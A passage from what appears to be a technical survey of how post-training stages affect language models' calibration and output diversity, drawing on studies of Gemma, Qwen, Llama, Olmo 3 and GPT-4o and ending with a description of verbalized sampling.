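| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 → 29.8 | 0.024 → 0.642 | 0.077 → 0.637 | 0.048 → 0.476 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 → 39.8 | 0.024 → 0.533 | 0.046 → 0.597 | 0.022 → 0.325 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 → 47.8 | 0.037 → 0.478 | 0.068 → 0.590 | 0.049 → 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 → 32.8 | 0.044 → 0.469 | 0.183 → 0.347 | 0.102 → 0.455 |
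| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 → 43.1 | 0.063 → 0.451 | 0.133 → 0.484 | 0.097 → 0.384 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 → 37.7 | 0.059 → 0.191 | 0.058 → 0.320 | 0.025 → 0.198 |

Calibration got worse after post-training in every case. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro changed by less than three points for the Gemma and Qwen models, so the cause was higher confidence rather than lost knowledge. In the Gemma 3 family, average confidence on GPQA rose from about 40% to over 90%.

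When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If this holds for the post-trained Gemma-3-12B, its average confidence was 0.93 on MMLU-Pro, 0.93 on GPQA and 0.96 on BBH, while its accuracy was 40%, 34% and 63%. One temperature might not correct all three, but a higher temperature can reveal differences that are hard to see when probabilities are close to 1. Hu and colleagues object to temperature scaling because it needs labelled examples for each task and cannot raise accuracy, but they don't report testing it. The results from Anthropic's models suggest that one temperature can sometimes work for several tasks.

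Llama-3.1-8B lost much less calibration than the others, and in another comparison its calibration improved. Sorensen and colleagues gave models examples of one person's answers or choices and asked them to predict the next. The data included answers to the World Values Survey and people's choices between chatbot responses. Post-training made calibration worse on all five datasets for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B. Average ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.22 for Gemma and from 0.04 to 0.18 for Qwen. For Llama-3.1-8B, calibration improved on four of the five datasets, and average ECE fell from 0.053 to 0.037.

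The improvement is small, and Sorensen and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. They also tried three prompt formats on each post-trained model and kept the best, which favours the post-trained models. Better calibration did not always mean better predictions. On one set of political opinions, Llama's ECE fell from 0.084 to 0.055, but its loss rose from 2.58 to 2.74. Still, the result shows that post-training does not always raise ECE. Between the same two Llama models, ECE rose on tests of facts and reasoning but fell on predictions about a person.

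### The chat format and a model's own answers

Evaluators usually give a base model plain text but put a post-trained model's prompt into a chat template, which marks off the user's turns from the assistant's. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effects of training and format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated these effects by also testing post-trained models without the template. They tested six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU.

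On average, post-training raised ECE by 0.131, and adding the template raised it by another 0.027. Training therefore caused most of the increase overall, but not in every family. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.118 with training and then to 0.167 with the template, so each contributed about half. For the 70B version, the template added slightly more than training did. For Qwen3 4B, training added 0.197 and the template only 0.002.

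For each of a question's four options, the researchers then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct, placing it either in the assistant's turn or in the user's. Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 0.16 when confidence was read from the probability of the word "true", 0.18 when the model stated a percentage, and 0.27 when it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". Expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with ECE differences of 0.08 to 0.11, and so did the open models on maths problems and on questions without listed options.

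Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer. They suggest that the model treats the presence of an answer in its own turn as evidence for that answer, since it would otherwise have written something else. That inference would be reasonable if the model had written the answer, but the researchers inserted each of the four options themselves, including ones the model would never have chosen.

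Presenting an answer as the user's is thus a simple way to get a better confidence estimate, but it doesn't remove the overconfidence. Confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the assistant's, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

Base models also did badly at stating percentages. Their average ECE was 0.39, compared with 0.61 for post-trained models in the chat format, even though the base models' token probabilities were well calibrated. To do well, a model has to state low percentages for three wrong options on every question, which is harder than stating its confidence in its chosen answer alone. This may be why the results are so much worse than those of *Just Ask for Calibration*, which recommends using stated confidence for models trained with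 RLHF.

### Calibration over meanings

Multiple-choice tests measure a model's confidence from a single token. Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether calibration also holds for open questions, measuring confidence as the share of 50 sampled responses that agreed in meaning. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a full sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones were as well calibrated as large ones. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

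Nakkiran and colleagues theorize that pretraining removes any miscalibration that a simple adjustment could fix. But a language model writes one token at a time, which makes whole answers harder to adjust. Suppose a model answers "Paris" in some form 70% of the time and should do so 60% of the time. Half of its responses open with "The", and 90% of those name Paris. The other half open with "Perhaps", and 50% of those do. To scale down every response that names Paris by the same factor, the model must open with "The" about 45% of the time and "Perhaps" about 55% of the time, then adjust the later words too. It therefore has to estimate how often each opening leads to Paris before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such estimates, the adjustment requires only a small addition to the model's computation.

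This gives a prediction they could test without knowing the correct answers. For five sizes of Qwen2.5, they trained a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) to predict the distribution of the base model's final answers to school maths problems from the question alone. Where the adapter predicted this distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated.

Base models were poorly calibrated on maths problems when they reasoned step by step, because they often could not predict at the outset which answer they would reach. They were underconfident. On school maths, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on school maths, but overconfident on harder problems. So calibration can be poor without post-training, and post-training doesn't always make models overconfident.

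Besides causing overconfidence, post-training can make a model's confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Cox and colleagues measured this ranking by AUROC in Llama 2 7B and its chat version. With 12 samples from one wording of each trivia question, the base model scored 87.5 and the chat model 79.2. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording of the question, so spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases raised its score to 83.6 but the base model's only to 88.1, closing about half the gap.

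### Which stage does the damage

Comparing a released base model with its post-trained version shows only the combined effect of all the training between them. Two studies examined the training stages separately, and they attribute the loss of calibration to different stages.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a version of it with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, while the DPO model was clearly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, since SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss and DPO does not.

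Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found the reverse. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B either on Alpaca, whose instructions and responses a GPT model wrote, or on an equally large sample from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They measured calibration on ordinary text, factual statements from Wikipedia and MMLU. SFT made calibration worse on all three, and Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant. RLHF on top of the Alpaca model did not significantly increase calibration error, even after three passes through the data.

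The damage from SFT need not contradict the theory, because cross-entropy favours calibration only on text like the training data, and only while the model's loss on new text of that kind stays low. Alpaca is a narrow dataset, and calibration generally got worse with each extra pass through it. After one pass through the more varied OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, but later passes reversed this. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the responses, although the two datasets also differ in who wrote them.

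Their evidence that RLHF doesn't harm calibration is weaker. They ran it with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Calibration also hardly deteriorated with further training when they used LoRA for SFT, so LoRA may have prevented damage that RLHF on all the weights would have caused. The model had already lost calibration when it was fine-tuned on Alpaca, so the experiment doesn't show what RLHF would do to a well-calibrated model. The preferences also came from GPT-4's rankings rather than from people.

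RLHF could plausibly cause overconfidence through its reward models. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that one open reward model gave plain statements the highest average score (4.0), followed by statements with an added expression of certainty (0.8) and hedged statements (−1.9). But these scores concern wording, and a model could learn to stop hedging without becoming more certain of its answers on a multiple-choice exam.

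The evidence suggests that DPO caused most of the damage in the Mistral lineage and SFT caused most of it in the LLaMA-7B lineage. For GPT-4, Gemma 3, Qwen and Llama 3.1, the before-and-after figures show that calibration changed, but not which stage changed it. They also can't explain why Llama 3.1 lost less than Gemma 3, because the two families differ in pretraining and in every later stage. Kadavath and colleagues compared RLHF models with base models and had no version with SFT alone.

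Even the Mistral comparison does not isolate the effect of the DPO objective, because the DPO stage also added new data and more training steps. A fairer test would continue ordinary SFT from the same SFT model, training on the preferred responses for as many steps as DPO used. If that training preserved calibration and DPO did not, the DPO objective would be the likely cause.

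## Output diversity before and after post-training

Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training narrows a model's responses, as they do about calibration. The argument began on internet forums in 2022, when the post *Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The post attributed this to RLHF, but OpenAI later revealed that it had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples.

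In a reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, researchers at the AI company Conjecture tried the same prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and it did not collapse onto 97. Across four such prompts, the base model's next-token probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the post-trained models. A commenter objected that next-token probabilities were the wrong measure, because a model can have many possible wordings at every step and still end every story with a wedding party. The commenter had found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than text-davinci-002's, and suggested comparing embeddings of whole texts.

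In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version. After RLHF, summaries of the same post shared more of their phrasing and were much closer in meaning. A measure of contradiction between the summaries did not change meaningfully.

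Kirk and colleagues also ran initial tests on instruction-following models and saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, work badly on long responses, so this is weak evidence that the loss is confined to summaries. At the optimum, a stronger KL penalty should keep the model closer to its SFT version, but in their runs it made the summaries less varied. Because they compared RLHF only with SFT, their figures exclude any diversity lost earlier, during SFT.

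O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured each step of a controlled pipeline in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They found that SFT and reward-based training affect the diversity of next-token predictions and of complete outputs in different ways, which may be why the two sides of the forum dispute observed different effects. Other studies attributed the loss in storytelling to DPO and the loss in reasoning to SFT. Karouzos and colleagues point out that none of this work separated the effects of the training method from those of the training data.

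### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summarisation, maths, code, stories and questions about contested values. Each model wrote 16 responses per prompt, usually to 500 prompts per task. The researchers removed any written reasoning and measured the average semantic distance between pairs of final answers. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. The recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, so its outputs would be more varied in normal use than their figures suggest.

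The models belong to three lines. Think models reason in writing before they answer, and their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million examples from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT starts from the Think model after SFT (Think-SFT) and uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much semantic distance remains after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

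| Line | After Think SFT | After Instruct SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | – | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 38 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | – | 93 |

Think loses 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and almost nothing afterwards. Karouzos and colleagues describe Instruct as losing 38% at SFT and another 23 points at DPO. That is correct relative to the base model, but the Instruct SFT stage raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level, because it started from a model that had already lost most of its diversity.

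The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the Instruct model. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct responses, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 out of a possible 16. Wording often became more varied, however. On story prompts, the score for variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, even though Think's stories were much closer to one another in meaning. This result supports the commenter's point about the wedding party.

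DPO had very different effects on the Think and Instruct lines, probably because Think had so little diversity left to lose. Reinforcement learning also raised Think's diversity slightly and lowered Instruct's. How much diversity a stage removes therefore depends on the starting model as well as the method, and a single before-and-after measurement of DPO is weak evidence of its effect in general.

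RL-Zero's 93% diversity figure is weak evidence for skipping SFT and DPO, because these models also stayed close to the base model in quality. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model got 56% right on a single attempt, the RL-Zero models 50% to 61%, Instruct 80% and Think 93%. A judge model preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time. Training that changes a model so little would probably preserve most of its diversity. The comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning could raise quality to Think's level and still keep diversity at 93%.

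Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine when and how sharply a model loses diversity, but not how much diversity it ends up with, since the Think and Instruct lines finish at similar levels. That conclusion rests on only two lines, which are not independent because every Instruct model descends from Think-SFT.

### Retraining a collapsed model

The step from Think-SFT to Instruct-SFT is an unplanned test of whether more fine-tuning can restore diversity. Karouzos and colleagues report that it recovered a median of 40% of what Think-SFT had lost. On GSM8K, for example, the semantic distance had fallen by 0.111, from 0.172 to 0.061, and retraining raised it by 0.044. The table applies the same calculation to their figures for every task. It also gives the distance for the finished Instruct model and for Think-SFT with its reasoning suppressed by starting each response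 with an empty reasoning section.

| Task | Base | Think-SFT | Think-SFT, no reasoning | Instruct-SFT | Loss regained | Finished Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.106 | 0.327 | 89% | 0.115 |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 0.239 | 0.095 | 0.084 | 0.218 | 85% | 0.062 |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.066 | 0.132 | 85% | 0.057 |
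| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.107 | 0.098 | 0.179 | 79% | 0.101 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.249 | 0.223 | 71% | 0.072 |
| TL;DR (Reddit summaries) | 0.353 | 0.168 | 0.293 | 0.268 | 54% | 0.207 |
| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.282 | 53% | 0.081 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 0.105 | 40% | 0.078 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.319 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.170 | 16% | 0.113 |
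| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.081 | 0.084 | 0.111 | 14% | 0.069 |
| PRISM (contested values) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.114 | 0.141 | 13% | 0.090 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.266 | 0.276 | 12% | 0.202 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.112 | 1% | 0.093 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.349 | 0.191 | 0.196 | 0.172 | −12% | 0.154 |
| WildBench (real user requests) | 0.335 | 0.160 | 0.191 | 0.129 | −18% | 0.118 |

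Hardly any of these tasks are close to the median. Seven regained more than half of the diversity they had lost, while seven others regained 16% or less, including two that lost slightly more. The second group includes stories, contested values and everyday requests, where users have the most to gain from variety.

Diversity may have recovered because the Instruct data came from more varied sources. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from several sources preserves more of a model's range of outputs than fine-tuning on data from few sources. But the Instruct data also contain function calls and leave out the written reasoning, and the model received millions of further examples. Any of these changes could have raised diversity.

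The missing reasoning matters most for summaries. On TL;DR and CNN/DailyMail, suppressing the reasoning added more variety to Think-SFT's outputs than the whole of the Instruct retraining did. Karouzos and colleagues write that suppression recovered no diversity on any task, but their figures show that it did on all three summarisation tasks. The finished Think model's news summaries became much worse without reasoning, so some of the added variety may be poor writing. On TruthfulQA, CRUXEval and both sets of MATH problems, suppression made little difference, so the change of format can't explain the recovery there.

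Errors may explain some of the difference in diversity. Think-SFT answered 92% of GSM8K problems correctly, while even the finished Instruct model answered only 80% correctly, and a less accurate model's answers to the same problem can vary in more ways.

Two further training runs would help identify the cause. One would continue SFT on the Think data for another 2.2 million examples, to measure the effect of extra training alone. The other would train the base model directly on the Instruct data. If that model also kept about 62% of the base model's diversity, training on the Think data first would not have affected average diversity, and the Instruct data would explain the level reached. If it kept 80%, the earlier collapse would have limited the recovery. Without that run, it is unclear whether the 40% reflects path dependence.

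The recovery also didn't last. After DPO and reinforcement learning, the Instruct model was less varied than Think-SFT on 12 of the 15 tasks. On TruthfulQA, where it had regained the most diversity, the distance fell from 0.327 to 0.158 after DPO and to 0.115 by the end.

### How much of the loss is quality control

Some of the variety lost in post-training was errors and irrelevant text. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that removing this text and changing how models present information explain most of the apparent loss. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, drawing five responses to each.

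By the study's simplest measure, the chat model's responses were much less diverse than the base model's. This measure is the number of distinct words two responses share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Average overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones. But the responses also grew much longer, from 37 to 412 words on the controversial questions and from 149 to 552 on the open-ended ones. The base model usually answered a controversial question with either yes or no, whereas the chat model tended to present both sides. Five chat responses could therefore resemble one another while each covered what the base model had spread over several responses.

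Lake and colleagues then looked for useful content that the chat model had dropped. They used GPT-4 to rate how helpful each base response was and how fully a chat response covered its content. Base responses with content missing from the chat response tended to be rated unhelpful. This supports their view, but GPT-4 made both judgements, and if it favours the style of chat models, it may have rated responses as unhelpful because they were written differently.

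They also showed that some narrowing requires no training. When they put three worked examples in the base model's prompt, its responses became more helpful but also overlapped more. Overlap rose to 0.23 on the controversial questions, about a third of the chat model's increase, and to 0.24 on the open-ended ones, just over half of the chat model's increase. The chat template accounts for part of the measured loss of calibration and may also account for part of the loss of diversity, since *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that templates themselves reduce diversity.

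Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured diversity only among outputs that met a quality threshold. Preference-trained models did well on this measure, although their wording and syntax were less varied. A model can score higher on such a measure by producing more acceptable outputs, even if those outputs are no more varied.

Karouzos and colleagues tested the objection that diversity falls because post-training removes errors. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured the distance between all responses and the distance between only the correct ones. For example, if post-training reduced the first distance from 0.30 to 0.10 and the second from 0.20 to 0.08, they would attribute 60% of the lost diversity (0.12 of 0.20) to narrowing among correct responses and the rest to the removal of errors.

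The genuine share was 83% on IFEval, between 57% and 64% on the maths tasks, 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval. IFEval checks only whether a response follows instructions about its form, such as a word limit, so correct responses can differ freely in content. The large share on IFEval suggests that narrowing may be greatest on tasks where correctness constrains a response least.

These percentages are rough. A prompt counts towards the second average only if a model answered it correctly at least twice, so the base model's average may leave out hard problems that Think's includes. The HumanEval result also depends on the measure. Text embeddings show almost no narrowing among correct programs, but Karouzos and colleagues also compared the programs' structure and found Think's solutions fairly uniform. Think's correct HumanEval programs had an average structural distance of 0.53. Correct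 programs by the base and RL-Zero models averaged 0.89, but on MBPP, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Narrowing has a practical drawback even on tasks with one right answer. A common way to improve accuracy is majority voting, which means sampling many responses and taking the most frequent answer. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, though Think had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between RL-Zero-Math and Think with its reasoning suppressed, which both got about 49% of MATH algebra problems right without voting. Voting raised RL-Zero-Math's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7, and RL-Zero-Math's correct responses were twice as diverse. Voting helps most when wrong answers differ from one another, so diversity among correct responses may be a sign of the benefit rather than its cause.

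No such split is possible for stories, because they have no correct answer. Post-training cut the effective number of distinct stories per prompt from 6.9 to about 2.6. A judge model still preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Each comparison uses one story from each model, so it can't show that a thousand users with the same idea would get much the same story. Putting several answers in one response, as Llama 2 Chat does with controversial questions, doesn't help someone who wants fifty different stories.

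Semantic distance may also miss some similarities between stories. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) examined stories' emotional arcs and openings, and found that both became less varied even in models trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. A method that restores the average distance between embeddings could therefore still leave stories with similar arcs and openings.

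### Default answers and steerability

A model that gives one answer by default may still be able to give others on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training that narrows a model's default answers also damages this ability, which the paper calls steerability. The test used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values, drawn from six pairs such as individualism and collectivism.

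For each pair, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model towards each side, for 12 runs per model. They used SFT on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama-3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They then asked the models held-out questions, including some on topics absent from training. To test steerability, they added an instruction to answer according to one side's values, and counted a question as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both sides.

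Before training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions. This fell to 27% after 48 training examples and to 0.9% after three passes through the data. By then the model favoured the trained side on every question when given no instruction. The other models showed the same pattern, and in the RLHF and DPO runs a weaker KL penalty led to a greater loss of steerability.

The collapse was much milder when the models answered in their own words. Their answers were scored from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. When instructed to argue against the side favored in training, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 at the end. It could still argue the opposing side in prose, even though it almost never chose that side's answer on multiple-choice questions, so a multiple-choice test alone would have suggested that the ability was almost gone.

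Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could still tell which answer matched which value. Llama-3.1 could do this for both sides on 76% of questions before training and 11% after. They then fine-tuned the collapsed models only on this recognition task, with no instructions to adopt either side. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose above 90%, while the models mostly kept their one-sided default. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so part of the gain may be transfer between similar tasks.

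This fine-tuning fully restored the steerability score that the one-sided training had lowered, but the models' default behaviour stayed as that training had left it. The result also shows that a model can score near zero on an ability that a little training restores.

These experiments are more extreme than ordinary post-training, in which developers combine many goals and seldom push a model towards one side of a single value. GPT-4.1 mini had already been post-trained, so its results show the effect of an additional stage rather than the change from a base model. The measure of default behaviour records only which answer is more likely, so a model that gave the trained side a probability of 0.51 on every question would count as fully collapsed, even though its sampled answers would be almost evenly split.

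The same researchers propose a way to prevent a one-sided default during training. A developer chooses a target share *q*(*s*) for each perspective *s*, and the training objective penalises departures from it. If ordinary RLHF would give that perspective a share of *p*(*s*), the new optimum is

$$p^*(s)\propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where α runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the strength of the new penalty. If RLHF would split two perspectives 95 to 5 and the target is an even split, an α of 0.5 gives 81 to 19. The responses within each perspective keep the relative probabilities that RLHF would give them.

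In a preliminary test with two settings, the method moved a model's stances on one pair of values closer to the target while a reward pushed the model to one side of another pair. For practical reasons, the researchers matched the target across all relevant prompts together instead of for each prompt. A model could therefore meet the target by always giving one answer to half the prompts and the opposite answer to the rest, with no diversity in its responses to any single prompt.

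## What prompting and sampling show about variety that remains in the model

When a post-trained model gives the same answer every time, training may have erased the alternatives, or the model may still be able to produce them under other conditions. Researchers can investigate this by changing only the prompt or the sampling settings. If the alternatives appear, training did not erase them, but if they don't, the result is inconclusive because a different prompt might have worked.

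### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In 200 separate requests at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B every time, so the instruction changed which answer GPT-4o gave but didn't produce a mix of the two.

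GPT-4o matched the target distributions far more closely when it could describe the whole distribution in one reply. The researchers tried eight prompts that requested one answer at a time, including one that named the bias and one that supplied 20 examples. Two other prompts requested a description of the distribution, either a list of 20 draws or a set of probabilities, from which ordinary software then drew 200 answers. The total variation distance, averaged over five targets, was between 0.43 and 0.52 for the single-answer prompts and 0.03 for both kinds of description. The table gives the distances for four of the ten prompts.

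| Target (%) | One answer | One answer, using a sampling procedure | List of 20 | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 50/50 (coin) | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 20/20/20/20/20 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The sampling procedure was to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and look up the matching answer. For the 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 means A. GPT-4o followed the procedure correctly, but its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time.

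GPT-4o was composing lists with the right proportions, not drawing items at random. Ten separate requests produced lists in almost the same order, and the simulated coin tended to alternate between heads and tails. When the researchers asked for a list of one item, the distance from the 70/30 target rose back to 0.30.

Because the prompt stated each target, a good description required little more than repeating it. Survey questions from the Pew Research Center tested knowledge better, since the prompt did not include the public's answers. Over 100 questions, GPT-4o's descriptions of public opinion were 0.22 away from the real results on average, compared with 0.46 for the usual method of collecting one answer from each of 100 simulated respondents. Descriptions were also closer on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst (0.34 versus 0.49). GPT-4o therefore has some knowledge of public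 opinion that its simulated respondents don't reflect, although 0.22 is still a sizeable error. The tasks also differ, since simulating respondents involves imitating people of a given age, race and party, while describing public opinion involves estimating a national result.

The severity of the collapse varies between models. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200. GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its answers. Its distance from the 70/30 target was 0.13, but its distance from the 40/10/0/10/40 target was 0.50.

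### The limits of temperature

Before sampling, a model gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit. The gap *g* between the logits of A and B is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and temperature divides that gap:

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}=e^{g/T}$$

After the 70/30 instruction, GPT-4o's gap was 14.75, which made A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Without the instruction, the gap was 6.5. A 70/30 split requires *g*/*T* to equal log(7/3), or 0.85, so with the instruction the temperature would have to be about 17. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, and at that temperature B would appear only about once in 1,600 answers.

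At a temperature of 17, which someone running an open model could set, a nonsense token with a logit 30 below A's would be almost a fifth as likely as A, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. Restricting the output to A and B would exclude the nonsense tokens, but the right temperature would still depend on the target. A 40/30/15/10/5 split would need a temperature above 55 just to get the ratio of the top two answers right. Someone who knows the target well enough to choose the temperature could sample from it with a random number generator instead.

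Temperature also can't change which answers are more likely than others, but post-training can. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 when models were asked for one at random. In the Olmo 3 base model, each digit had a probability between 6% and 14%, for an effective number of 9.3 digits. In the Think model, 3 had a probability of 69% and 7 had 15%, for an effective number of 1.9. The digits 4 and 5 were more likely than 7 in the base model but less likely in Think, so no temperature could restore the base model's probabilities.

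In longer text, a higher temperature makes both good alternatives and errors more likely. Suppose a model gives one good next token a probability of 0.9 and nine other good tokens 0.01 each, and spreads the last 0.01 over 100,000 bad ones. A temperature of 1.2 raises the combined share of the nine alternatives from 9% to 15%, but also the share of bad tokens from 1% to 12%. If every step looked like this, the chance of writing 20 tokens without a bad one would fall from 82% to 8%.

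A rule that keeps only the ten most likely tokens would work perfectly in this example. *Sampling More, Getting Less* shows that such rules work less well in practice because valid and invalid tokens are interleaved in a real model's ranking, so any cut-off either drops valid tokens or admits invalid ones. The researchers also used a judge model to identify valid tokens and sampled only from those for the first two steps. Semantic diversity was 0.40 with this filter, 0.33 with the best cut-off rule and 0.25 with no filter. The scores varied widely around these averages, but the result suggests that valid alternatives remain in the model's distribution and that ordinary sampling seldom reaches them.

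Raising the sampling temperature can make a model's output as varied as real text but less like it. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that a temperature of about 1.9 made OLMo's output as varied as its training data, measured by entropy. But more of the output fell outside the range of the real text, and a separate language model assigned it a lower probability.

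### How post-training affects sampling

Jang and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions on the five targets in the table. After post-training, the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models were already unreliable samplers, and all three missed both of the uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30. Post-training did improve Llama on the 70/30 target, where the distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

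In OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the average distance grew at every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Each stage started from the previous one, so these figures don't show what DPO or RLVR would do alone.

More training does not necessarily cause this damage. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as the post-trained Qwen2.5 and was trained on trillions more tokens of non-instruction text. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

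The base models saw worked examples in plain text, while the post-trained models saw a chat template, so the prompt could explain part of the difference. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues kept the plain-text prompt and varied only the weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the post-trained model's, then added a fraction α of the difference back to the base model:

$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

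For Qwen2.5, the average distance rose from 0.20 at an α of 0 to 0.29 at 0.5 and 0.46 at 1. Extrapolating beyond the released model, to an α of 1.25, raised it to 0.52. OLMo-2's SFT update had little effect up to an α of 0.5. The distance then rose from 0.25 to 0.32 at 1 and 0.41 at 1.25. The change in weights therefore causes most of Qwen2.5's loss. The released model's distance was 0.54 with its chat template, so the prompt may account for about another 0.08.

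Post-training did not damage descriptions in the same way. Llama's base model could already write 20-item lists in roughly the right proportions, and the post-trained version's lists matched the target proportions more closely for four of the five targets.

### Verbalized sampling

In verbalized sampling, a prompting method introduced by Zhang and colleagues, the model describes a distribution of responses to an open-ended task. The user requests several responses in one reply, usually five, each with a probability. The user can also request only unlikely responses, such as those with a probability below 0.10. The researchers argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request, and that the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set of answers.

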